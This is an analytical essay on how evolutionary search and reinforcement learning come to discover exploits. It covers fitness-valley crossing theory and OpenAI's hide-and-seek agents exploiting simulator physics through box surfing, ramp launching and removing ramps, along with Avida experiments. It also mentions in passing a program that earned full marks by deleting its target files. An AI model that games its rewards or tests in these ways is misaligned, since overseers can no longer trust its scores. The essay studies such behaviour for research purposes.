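The program in the example discards a worse version immediately, but in a breeding population a slightly less fit individual often leaves some descendants before its line dies out, and any of them may acquire the missing mutation. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling, because the population crosses the fitness valley although most of its members never enter it. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) analyses it for cells that accumulate mutations on the way to cancer. *The rate at which asexual populations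 cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) extends the theory to valleys with any number of intermediate mutations and any loss of fitness.

In the simplest case, a population of N individuals needs two mutations. The first occurs at rate μ₀ per individual per generation and lowers fitness by δ. The second occurs at rate μ₁ in individuals that already have the first, and the pair raises fitness by s. Weissman and colleagues calculate the chance p that an individual with only the first mutation will have a descendant with both, whose own descendants then take over the population:

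p ≈ ½ · (−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₁s))

New first mutants appear at a rate of Nμ₀ per generation and a fraction p of them succeed, so the average wait is about 1/(Nμ₀p) generations. This holds when Nμ₀ is well below 1 and the population is too large for the first mutation to take it over by chance.

When δ is very small, p is close to √(μ₁s). The square root arises because a neutral line of descent grows and shrinks by chance. The line survives for T generations with a probability of about 1/T, and if it does, it grows to about T members and has contained about T² individuals in all. It needs about 1/(μ₁s) individuals to have a good chance of success, so it has to last about 1/√(μ₁s) generations, which has a probability of about √(μ₁s). When δ is large, p falls to about μ₁s/δ because a harmful line rarely grows beyond about 1/δ members.

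Suppose that N is 10,000, both mutation rates are 1 in 100,000, and the pair raises fitness by 10% (again invented numbers).

- If the first mutation is neutral, the average wait is about 10,000 generations.
- If it lowers fitness by 0.1%, the wait is about 16,000 generations.
- If it lowers fitness by 5%, the wait is about 500,000 generations.
- If its bearers leave no descendants at all, both mutations must occur in the same individual at once, which takes about 10 million generations.

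A very shallow valley therefore takes little longer to cross than a plateau. Even with a 5% loss, tunnelling is twenty times faster than waiting for both mutations to occur together.

The difference between plateaus and valleys widens when the exploit needs a third mutation. With the same rates, another neutral intermediate makes success about ten times less likely, if the population is large enough. Another intermediate that lowers fitness by 5% makes it about 5,000 times less likely. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory for two and three mutations against computer simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The predictions matched the simulations well, but were off by about 30% at one boundary between regimes.

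The estimate for an evolved exploit therefore depends on how the system selected parents as well as on what the half-finished version scored. If every individual breeds in proportion to its fitness, a creature that scores 1% below its rivals will usually have nearly as many offspring as they do. If only the top few breed, the same 1% may leave it with none, in which case the estimate for simultaneous mutations applies. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* describes another way selection can weaken. In its simulations, individuals with identical genes differed in fitness, and populations crossed fitness valleys faster when these differences lasted for several generations.

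### The length and depth of a valley

A valley's length is the number of changes between its two sides, and its depth is the amount of reward lost on the way. Which matters more depends on whether the search ever accepts a change that lowers reward.

Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, compared the two kinds of search on an artificial valley. Neighbouring points on the path across it differ by one bit, and the score falls steadily to the bottom, then rises steadily to a higher peak. The (1+1) algorithm rejects any loss, however small, so it has to jump from the starting point to the first point on the other side that scores at least as well. If that point is ℓ bits away, the expected time for the jump grows as nˡ, regardless of the valley's depth.

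The Metropolis algorithm changes one bit at a time and accepts a loss of Δ with probability e^(−αΔ), where a larger α makes acceptance less likely. These probabilities multiply, so a descent of total depth d has a combined acceptance probability of e^(−αd), regardless of the number of steps. The expected time grows roughly as n · e^(αd), plus a comparatively short time for the climb on the other side.

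A genome of 10,000 bits might face a valley that loses 3 points in three steps and then gains 6 in the next three. The nearest genome that makes up the loss is five steps from the start, so a search that accepts no losses needs about 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, trials, leaving out constant factors. With α = 1, the Metropolis algorithm needs at most a few hundred thousand. If every gain and loss is ten times as large, the search that accepts no losses needs the same number of trials, but Metropolis needs at least several trillion. A smaller α would reduce that number, but if α is too small, the search accepts losses so often that it has trouble climbing. Oliveto and colleagues therefore assume slopes steep enough, relative to α, for the search to climb.

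The path in their valley is narrow, and at each point the search is as likely to try a step forward as a step back. In *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) call such problems essentially one-dimensional and warn against drawing general conclusions from them. They studied a "cliff", where the score rises with every correct bit, drops once near the top, and then rises again to the best solution. Even with the best possible setting, the Metropolis algorithm was slower on most cliffs than the (1+1) algorithm, although the problem seems ideal for it because it has to accept only one loss. Below the cliff, most of the bits are already correct, so most flips make a correct bit wrong. Such a flip takes the search back to the edge, and the algorithm always accepts it because the edge scores higher.

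Many half-built exploits probably resemble the cliff more than the narrow path, because there may be one way to complete the exploit and dozens of ways to lose the part that already works. A search that tolerates losses can then enter the valley many times without crossing it. Tolerating losses does speed up search on the DLB benchmark, where a better solution is always two flips away. Doerr and colleagues put the speedup at a factor of roughly n.

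### Multiplying the chances in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning policy usually chooses its actions partly at random, so it can find an exploit in a single episode without any change to its parameters. If the exploit needs several behaviours that occur independently, the probability that an episode contains all of them is the product of their individual probabilities.

Suppose an exploit needs six behaviours, and each occurs independently in 1% of episodes. The chance of all six occurring in one episode is 0.01⁶, so the first success takes about 10¹² episodes on average. At a million episodes a day, that is more than 2,700 years. If the agent has already learned four of the behaviours for other reasons, and does each in half of its episodes, the chance rises to 0.5⁴ × 0.01², or 1 in 160,000. At the same speed, the first success then takes about four hours on average.

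Even if neither agent is rewarded for any part of the exploit as such, the second is far more likely to find it, because ordinary play rewarded four of the parts separately. An agent that is already good at moving boxes and climbing ramps only has to combine those skills, so what it could do before the exploit appeared matters more than the number of behaviours in the exploit. A run of a few hundred million games, like the one in hide-and-seek, would probably include a chance success at six independent behaviours if each occurred in about 4% of games. Restarting episodes partway through a demonstration also improves the odds, because the agent no longer has to produce the earlier behaviours by chance.

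Until the first success, the reward gives the agent no direction. A policy gradient method, the most direct way to train a policy on its returns, estimates how to change the parameters from a batch of B episodes:

g = (1/B) · (R₁v₁ + … + R_Bv_B)

Here R is the return of an episode, and v is the change in the parameters that would most quickly make that episode's actions more likely. If every return is zero, g is zero and the parameters do not change, as with Salimans and colleagues' method.

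The true gradient, averaged over all possible episodes, is not quite zero. Suppose each behaviour has its own parameter θ and occurs with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If P is the product of the six probabilities, the slope of P with respect to one θ is P(1 − q). This is about 10⁻¹² for the agent with six unlearned behaviours, and about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a behaviour that the more skilled agent has yet to learn. With batches of 10,000 episodes, even the more skilled agent would succeed in only about one batch in sixteen, and the gradient estimate from every other batch would be zero.

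A plateau is harder for a policy gradient than for evolution. The evolving program in the first example kept neutral changes, so it could accumulate three flips one at a time in about 450 trials. A policy gradient accumulates nothing while all returns are equal, so the whole exploit has to occur by chance in one episode. The expected search time therefore multiplies with each behaviour the exploit requires, as it does in an evolutionary valley. Other rewards or an exploration bonus can still change the policy, but those signals come from outside the plateau.

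Progress can be fast once successes begin, because doubling the chance of one behaviour doubles P and also doubles the slope for each of the others. The reward curve may stay flat for most of a run and then rise steeply, even if the agent crossed no valley. A sudden jump in reward is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the path before it.

### Where the estimates mislead

These waiting times are averages, and individual runs vary a great deal. If the chance per trial is constant, a search has about a 10% chance of succeeding within a tenth of the average time, so a discovery that early is only mildly surprising. Success within a ten-thousandth of the average time is strong evidence that some assumption in the estimate is wrong. For example, the intermediate steps may have been rewarded, or one mutation may have produced several parts at once.

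The mistaken assumption is often that only one combination works. If a thousand different sets of five flips would produce the exploit, the estimate falls from 780 million trials to about 780,000. Researchers usually don't know how many alternatives exist, because they see only the one the search found. If the question is whether finding any exploit at all was surprising, unrelated exploits count too.

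Having several routes to the same combination speeds up the search, but not always in proportion to their number. Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. Weissman and colleagues show that if all the intermediates are equally harmful, and harmful enough, the population reaches the combination 120 times faster than if only one order were possible. If all the intermediates are neutral, it gets there only about 14 times faster, because the routes share intermediates and a lucky line of descent on one route would often have succeeded on another. Their formulas assume that individuals do not mate. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) explain in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that recombination can speed up the crossing by bringing mutations together or slow it down by separating them again.

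In reinforcement learning, assuming that behaviours occur independently can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose again that each of six behaviours occurs on its own in 1% of episodes, but that an agent which does the first has a 30% chance of going on to do each of the others. The chance of all six is then 0.01 × 0.3⁵, and the average wait falls from 10¹² episodes to about 41,000. This is plausible when one behaviour puts the agent in a position to do the next, as when a robot that has pushed a crate to a wall keeps bumping into it. If a behaviour instead uses up the time or moves the object that the next one needs, the product of the separate chances overestimates the chance of all six.

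The number of behaviours depends partly on how someone describes the trick, and people working in hindsight tend to list too many. One person may list three behaviours (push the crate, climb it, jump), while another replaces the push with five (approach the crate, turn towards it, grip it, pull it, let go). If both assign a probability of 1% to each behaviour, their estimates differ by a factor of 100 million.

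Episodes saved before the discovery provide a better basis for the estimate. One can measure how often the first behaviour occurred, then how often the second occurred in episodes that already contained the first, and so on, and multiply these frequencies. The product accounts for dependence between the behaviours, and it doesn't change if one behaviour is split into two. In the crate example, suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 saved episodes include a push to the wall, and 30 of those also include a climb. No saved episode contains the finished trick, so the chance that the robot then jumps from the crate has to be guessed. If it is 1 in 1,000, the exploit should take about 3.3 million episodes.

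## Following the reward through training: hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2019 is still the fullest record of a reinforcement learner's path to an exploit. They counted the games between one strategy and the next, tracked how far the agents moved each kind of object, and repeated the training under changed conditions. They did not publish how saved versions of the seekers scored against the same hiders, so whether the path to box surfing was rewarded has to be inferred. There is far more evidence for this inference than for any about the evolved creatures.

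### The rules and the reward

Each game puts one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that change from game to game. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view.

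A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and every seeker gets the opposite. Agents also get −10 for straying outside a square 18 metres wide. There is no reward for touching a box, climbing a ramp or getting closer to a hider, and no penalty for moving.

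Leaving the penalty aside, a seeker's total lies between −144 and +144, and each step with a hider in view is worth 2 points more than a step without one. This scoring separates many more outcomes than a simple win or loss would. A seeker that breaks into a fort with 20 steps left and keeps a hider in view scores −124 + 20 = −104, which is 40 points better than never getting in. A one-step glimpse over a wall also raises the score.

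Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play, having them play against copies of themselves. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Hiders and seekers shared one set of network parameters, but each agent acted on its own observations. Training with separate parameters for each agent also produced all six stages but took more games.

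A second network, the critic, predicts future reward from the current situation. Training credits an action when things turn out better than the critic predicted. Later differences between outcome and prediction also count towards that credit, but with this experiment's settings their weight halves about every 13 steps. More distant rewards therefore affect an action's credit mainly through the critic's predictions. For example, once the critic has learned that a seeker on top of a wall usually sees a hider soon, climbing the wall earns credit immediately.

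The critic had access to the whole arena, including hiders behind walls. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agents could see, training with the same amount of compute never got past the stage at which seekers use ramps. But the critic learns from rewards that agents received, so it has no basis for passing credit back to the early steps of a trick until some games have ended in success.

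### Six stages of strategy

The agents went through six stages, each a response to the one before. The last count in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which places box surfing slightly later than the table does, at almost 390 million games.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee, seekers pursue | Start of training |
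| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the spare boxes before they build | 458 million |

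These counts are approximate. When Baker and colleagues measured how training batch size affected learning, their default model took 132.3 million games (31.7 billion time steps over 34 hours) to reach ramp defence, about 20% more than the 110 million in their main account.

Baker's team attributes the sequence to an autocurriculum, in which competing learners keep creating new tasks for each other. In an ordinary curriculum, someone writes the tasks in advance. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), for example, describes a version with four prepared levels of difficulty, in which hiders moved up a level whenever their reward passed a threshold. Baker's team wrote no such levels. Seekers needed ramps because the hiders had built forts, and they needed another way in once the hiders locked the ramps.

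An autocurriculum can make the path to an exploit look less rewarded than it was. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the behaviour that scored well changed. At around 100 million games, a seeker gained many points by climbing a ramp into a fort. After the hiders began to lock the ramps away, climbing a ramp rarely gained anything, but the seekers still had the skill and could use it for box surfing. Someone who examined only the later games might conclude that the seekers had learned to climb without a reward, because the reward had mostly disappeared by then, like the temporary variant b₃ in Edhan and Hellman's model.

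### What the seekers already knew

Baker and colleagues illustrate box surfing with snapshots from one game. A lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall, and the seeker surfs over on a square box and jumps in. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the seeker needed one to get onto its box.

The table breaks the trick into actions and compares each with what the agents had learned by the ramp defence stage. The last column is an inference from the earlier stages.

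| Action | Earlier practice | New for box surfing? |
|---|---|---|
| Drag a loose box to a locked ramp | Hiders dragged boxes, and seekers dragged ramps | Only the destination |
| Climb the ramp | Ramp use | No |
| Step from the ramp onto the box | Seekers had jumped from ramps into forts | Slightly |
| Grab the box while standing on it | None reported | Yes |
| Push towards the fort while holding it | Chasing, and dragging objects | Only the effect |
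| Jump down inside the fort | Ramp use | No |

The seekers therefore had to learn only about two new behaviours, taking a box to a ramp and gripping it from above. They could then ride the box, because agents could already push themselves along without touching the ground. Ordinary play had made most of the six actions in the sequence common, so multiplying their odds as if all six were unfamiliar would greatly overestimate how long the seekers would take to find the exploit.

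There is some evidence, however, that the agents could not easily reuse familiar actions in a new context. Baker and colleagues gave trained agents five new tasks in the same simulator, including building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents with hide-and-seek training learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI, where the team did the work, explains that the agents clearly had the skill but could not use it in a new context after only a little training. A seeker that could drag a ramp to a fort may likewise have needed a lot of practice to drag a box to a ramp. This would help explain why surfing appeared 270 million games after ramp defence, whereas ramp defence appeared only 10 million games after ramp use.

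### Partial rewards in easy games

The random layouts make a reward slope plausible. A loose box would sometimes have started beside the place where a hider locked a ramp, so a seeker that had only half learned to surf would not have had to fetch the box.

A rough calculation shows that such games need not have been rare. Suppose a seeker on a ramp can step onto any box that starts in a particular patch of 2 square metres beside it. The 18-metre square covers 324 square metres, so a box placed at random starts in that patch about 0.6% of the time. With two ramps and three loose boxes, at least one box starts in such a patch in nearly 4% of games, or roughly 10 million of the 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing. The true number could be much lower if boxes seldom start near the edge, where the hiders left the ramps.

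Short rides may have been rewarded too. Quanta Magazine reports that a box let seekers see over walls as well as move around. A seeker standing on a box far from a fort looks over the wall at a shallow angle and misses a hider close behind it. The angle gets steeper nearer the fort, so each metre of the ride should improve the seeker's chance of seeing a hider, which earns 2 points per step. A seeker that got onto a box beside a ramp, accidentally gripped the box and drifted a few metres could then have scored slightly better than one that stayed on the ground.

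Forts with holes are a less convincing source of partial reward. Any seeker that walks up to a hole gets the reward, so arriving on a box gives no advantage. Imperfect defences probably helped in another way, by preserving older skills. Whenever a hider left a ramp unlocked, seekers could still gain points by climbing it, so training kept reinforcing that skill.

Baker and colleagues also varied how much the games differed from one another. The table below gives the number of stages that emerged in each condition.

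| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varying shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

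Box surfing emerged with one hider, one seeker and a fixed set of boxes, so its discovery did not depend on occasional games in which seekers outnumbered hiders or the number of boxes was unusually convenient. It did not emerge in any condition without walls. In two of those conditions, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields instead of building forts.

This fits the idea that varied layouts provided easy versions of the task, but walls also make forts easier to build. A hider can use a wall as one side of a fort, which saves time and leaves more boxes unused. Without walls, there may be fewer closed forts to break into and fewer loose boxes to ride. The table lacks the most informative condition, which would keep the random walls but fix the starting positions to test whether boxes that started near ramps mattered. The only condition with fixed positions also had no walls.

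Later experiments give better evidence that starting positions matter, although they concern the earlier stages. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), whose first author had been on Baker's team, returned to a simpler arena from the original work, with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp. It enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres and used at least eight training runs per condition. When the boxes and ramp started at random positions, 60% of runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence. In another condition, a second learner, called the teacher, chose where these objects started and earned a reward when the agents' predictions of their own scores were wrong. All of those runs reached ramp defence. The agents still had to discover the strategies themselves and earned the usual hide-and-seek rewards, so the choice of layouts made the difference.

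Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, explain why a good starting point can save so much time. In their example, a player of rock-paper-scissors earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row, and a single loss or draw ends the game. A player choosing at random wins ten in a row about once in 59,000 games. If training starts at the last round and moves back one round at a time, the number of games needed grows only in proportion to n. They applied the idea to the corner-room arena by restarting games from earlier situations in which the agents were learning quickly. Training reached all four stages possible there with half as much experience as ordinary self-play. A box that happens to start beside a ramp similarly lets the seeker practise the end of the trick before the beginning.

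### Sealed forts and free experiments

In many games, the fort has no gaps and the seeker cannot get over the wall, so it scores −144 whatever it does, whether that is dragging boxes, climbing a locked ramp or standing still. Partial versions of box surfing that neither reach the fort nor give a view into it then score the same as standing still.

Experimenting didn't lower the seekers' score in such games. They kept experimenting because the policy chose its actions partly at random, and because Baker and colleagues gave a small bonus for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. Where every action leads to the same score, that bonus is the only steady influence on the policy, and it favours variety without favouring boxes over anything else.

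The reward could start to reinforce riding only if successful rides first occurred by chance, and often enough to affect the updates. Each round of updates used a store of 3.2 million time steps, or about 13,000 games counted from a single agent's perspective. If a seeker completed the trick by accident once in a million games, a success would appear in about one store in 75, and later updates could easily erase its small effect. The seekers might therefore have learned nothing even from several hundred accidental successes spread over 270 million games.

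The batch-size tests are consistent with the idea that rare successes drive learning. With batches of 32,000 or more short stretches of play, agents reached ramp defence after roughly the same number of games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it within the number of games OpenAI allowed. This may be because a small batch usually contains too few successes to stand out from the noise. But small batches can also destabilise training in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

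According to Kanitscheider and Edwards, an agent discovers a skill when it happens to handle an object in a way that gives it an advantage, and a larger arena makes that accident less likely. The effect is greater when several accidents have to coincide. If doubling the arena halves the chance of each one, a skill that needs three at once should take eight times as long to discover. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the original experiment on their own training system and then doubled the arena. On the same hardware, agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. That looks more like a series of single accidents, each followed by a reward, than like several unrewarded steps at once. They report nothing beyond ramp defence, so it is unknown whether the same holds for box surfing.

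### What could have lowered the reward

Moving carries no penalty, so the most likely way for a seeker to lose reward on the way to box surfing is by losing time. If it goes to fetch a box while a hider is in the open, it gives up 2 points for every step in which it would otherwise have had the hider in view.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiders are exposed in 20% of games and that fetching a box wastes 30 steps of sight in each. The seeker loses 60 points in those games, or 12 points per game on average. If a successful ride into a sealed fort gains 60 steps of sight, it is worth 120 points. Fetching boxes therefore lowers the average score until the ride succeeds in one in eight of the remaining games. The loss disappears if the seeker fetches boxes only when it can't find a hider any other way. A policy whose input includes whether a hider is in view could learn that distinction,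 so the valley in reward could have been shallow or absent.

Seekers may also have lost reward at the edge of the arena, where the hiders left the ramps. An agent that strayed too far out received −10, as much as it would lose by missing a hider for five steps. Seekers that practised beside the ramps may have got this penalty more often than seekers that stayed near the fort, but Baker and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

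No published experiment isolates box surfing by removing one element and repeating the training. A direct test would train seekers against a frozen set of ramp-defending hiders, once with ordinary layouts and once with every loose box far from the ramps. A second pair of runs could remove the points for seeing hiders from the top of a box. For now, a slow and uneven slope seems the best explanation, because the reward rule gave points for brief sightings, the random layouts probably offered short versions of the trick, and most of its parts had earned points earlier. The evidence can be explained without the seekers having crossed a valley, though it does not rule out a plateau.

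### Two variants with food

Two other games the same team tried in the simulator show how a disincentive or a harder requirement affects discovery. In one, hiders earned extra points for eating a food pellet while out of sight. Each time a hider ate the pellet, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a fort around the whole square to eat safely.

When the square was one-sixth as wide as the arena, large forts emerged after about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, the team's measure of training experience. At one-fifth, the forts took three times as long to emerge. At one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and settled on a small fort that protected only themselves.

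This outcome looks more like a valley than anything in the main game. A small closed fort keeps the hiders safe. A larger fort with a gap in it lets the seekers look in, so the hiders lose points for hiding and cannot eat. Hiders with too few boxes or too little time to close a large fort reliably do worse by attempting one. Baker and colleagues do not analyse the failure, and a long plateau could also explain it. Either way, it shows that large-scale self-play can get stuck at a modest strategy even though a better one may exist.

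In the food-protection game, three hiders had to guard 50 pellets from two seekers. Each pellet a seeker collected gave its team 3 points and took 3 from the hiders. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner, then walled them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food instead. Pushing the seekers away probably helped even without the wall, because a seeker that starts farther from the food has less time to collect it. The wall would then have added to that gain.

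The game also penalized hiders 1 point for each time step they were too close to the arena's walls, and the team tried three versions of this penalty.

| When the penalty applied | Samples until trapping emerged | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | Pushed the seekers into a corner, with one hider staying inside the trap |
| After the preparation phase | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Pushed them into a corner, got out, and closed the trap |
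| Throughout the game | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | Stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the time to discovery. In the second version, a hider that stayed beside the wall could lose up to 100 points, the value of 33 pellets. A group that had learned to push but not to get away might therefore have gained little, yet the hiders still learned the complete trick. A doubling is also much smaller than the 800-fold difference between a slope and a valley in the earlier bit-flipping example. The penalty seems to have slowed progress along a rewarded path without blocking it.

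This is only a rough measure of the effect of a penalty along the path, because the behaviour changed along with the penalty. Escaping from the corner before closing the trap takes more coordination than staying inside, and pushing with a box takes more skill than pushing directly. Either difference could have delayed discovery even without a penalty. The penalty also applied to the finished strategy, so it reduced the final reward as well as the reward along the way.

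### Other flaws the agents used, and whether surfing was cheating

OpenAI warns that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways the designers did not intend. Packt Hub lists three examples besides surfing:

- Before the team introduced a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.
- Hiders exploited the physics of contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area.
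- Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upward.

All three exploits were probably small extensions of behaviour that already earned points. Hiders were running from seekers in the first stage, and each extra metre delayed capture. Hiders that already defended against ramps could do so more thoroughly by removing them. Seekers that took ramps to walls would sometimes have hit a wall at an unusual angle and flown over it. None of these exploits needs a long series of unrewarded steps, although the team published no training curves for them.

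People disagree about whether box surfing belongs on this list. Baker and colleagues mention it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and call such results unwanted behaviours. But they also count it as one of the six stages that support their main claim, that competition can produce sophisticated tool use. Quanta Magazine treats it as an innovation and notes that no rule prohibited climbing on boxes. Bowen Baker told the magazine that it surprised and excited the team.

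The disagreement over box surfing comes from two meanings of cheating. The seekers won by finding hiders, which was the purpose of the game, whereas the program that deleted its target files got full marks without repairing anything. But the seekers travelled by using an unintended gap in the physics. Box surfing therefore exploits the environment but not the scoring rule. Someone who regards the simulator's physics as the rules of the game can reasonably call it legitimate play, though whether it counts as cheating doesn't affect whether training rewarded the path.

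### Reading the training curves

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues suggest this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Someone looking for a rise in reward would have missed the sixth stage. Kanitscheider and Edwards also found that reward fluctuated too much to track progress, so they tracked the ramp's movement instead.

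Measures of behaviour are better but can also mislead. Box surfing showed up as a slight rise in the distance boxes moved after the preparation phase. Seekers that pushed boxes around aimlessly would have caused the same rise, because total distance does not depend on direction. Finding out when the first partial successes occurred would require a more specific count, such as the number of games in which a seeker stood on a box and moved with it. Such a count could also show whether short rides came before long ones.

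Averaging can also make a sudden discovery look gradual. The main curves in the hide-and-seek study are averages of three training runs. If each run's curve jumped when the agents discovered surfing, but this happened at 300, 380 and 460 million games, the average would change in three smaller steps, which smoothing would turn into a gradual slope. The individual runs, which Baker's team plotted as dotted lines, are better evidence of how abrupt a discovery was.

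Three runs are also weak evidence of how reliably training finds an exploit. Even if all three reached box surfing, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would succeed about 5% of the time.

Later reruns have not settled the matter. Mei and colleagues used the original settings but measured progress only up to ramp defence. The corner-room arena gives surfing little chance to develop, because the hiders defend themselves by pulling the only ramp inside. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (October 2026) had pretrained AI models play a one-against-one version, carrying written notes from each round of five games to the next. Hiders built shelters by round 4, and seekers crossed walls with ramps by round 10. Chi and colleagues report no box surfing, and they caution against comparing these models directly with the 2019 agents, which began with no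 knowledge of objects or tools.

The same caution applies to failures. In the enlarged corner-room arena, 25% of ordinary runs reached ramp defence. At that rate, a researcher who did only three runs would have a 42% chance of never seeing it, and might then wrongly conclude that the environment did not allow it.

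## Taking the intermediate rewards away: experiments with digital organisms

Researchers using Avida, a platform on which small self-copying programs evolve, let populations evolve a difficult ability, then started again from the same ancestor with some or all of the easier abilities unrewarded. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment for hide-and-seek, which would remove the partial rewards that may have led the seekers to box surfing.

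The difficult ability is a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". The experimenters wanted it to evolve and rewarded programs that computed it, so it is not an exploit. It is still useful here because Avida can record every ancestor of a program, which lets researchers follow the path to EQU one mutation at a time. Selection responds only to the score, so a search that needs stepping stones to reach an intended target should also need them to reach an unintended one of similar difficulty.

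### How Avida rewards computation

An Avida organism is a program with a simulated processor that runs it. Some of its instructions copy the program into an offspring, one instruction at a time, and copying errors produce mutations. Each offspring replaces the program in a nearby cell on a grid, so programs that copy themselves faster become more common.

A program can also speed itself up by earning more running time. Avida supplies 32-bit strings and gives extra time to a program that outputs the correct result of a rewarded logic function. For EQU, the output must have a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and the program gets no reward for EQU unless all 32 bits are correct.

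Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, performs logic. It compares two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Every function in the table requires at least one nand operation, plus other instructions that read, move and output the numbers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues doubled the reward for each additional nand operation a function requires.

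| Function | Fewest nand operations | Running time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that computes both NOT and AND gets eight times the running time of one that computes neither. Repeating a function brings no further reward. The shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand took 19 instructions.

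Their ancestor could copy itself but could not compute anything, and 35 of its 50 instructions were filler that did nothing. No single mutation could give it even NOT or NAND, so every population first had to cross a short plateau, presumably while mutations accumulated in the filler without affecting the score.

### EQU without its stepping stones

Each population started as 3,600 copies of the ancestor and evolved for about 16,000 generations, with roughly one mutation for every four or five offspring. The three sets of runs differed only in which functions Avida rewarded.

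| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, each leaving a different one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single function or pair of functions had to be rewarded. The fall from 46% to 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

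In Avida, the search needed some intermediate rewards to reach EQU, but it could replace a missing one with another. Removing only the one that looked responsible would have had little effect, and an investigator might have concluded that EQU didn't need any. A removal test for an exploit therefore has to remove all the plausible intermediate rewards together at least once.

When Lenski and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards, EQU did not evolve in any of 50 populations. These populations tried an average of 21.5 million different genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded, so a shortage of attempts does not explain the failure. But 50 failures don't prove that EQU can't evolve without those rewards. If each population had a 6% chance of evolving it, all 50 would still fail about 5% of the time.

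Removing the intermediate rewards also affected genome length. Populations rewarded only for EQU tended to have smaller genomes, while genomes that evolved EQU had usually grown longer beforehand. A short genome may have less room to assemble a new function without damaging the instructions for copying. Genome length could therefore account for some of the difference between 23 successes and none, although removing the rewards was still the initial cause.

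A later experiment helps to explain what the intermediate rewards contributed. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) ran 20 populations without rewarding any function. Mutation alone produced seven of the nine functions at some point, but very few programs had them at any one time. NOR appeared in 12 of the 20 populations, but never in more than eight programs at once. With Avida's usual rewards, NOR ended up in about 85% of a population of up to 3,600 programs.

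So the search could find NOR without a reward but could not keep it. When only eight programs can perform a function, evolution has very few chances to build on it before it disappears. A reward that spreads the function to 3,000 programs multiplies those chances several hundred times in each generation. XOR and EQU, the two functions that never arose in the unrewarded populations, probably need those extra chances to evolve.

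### One lineage, mutation by mutation

Lenski and colleagues traced the most abundant program at the end of one successful run back to the ancestor. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most were single mutations, but eight combined two or three.

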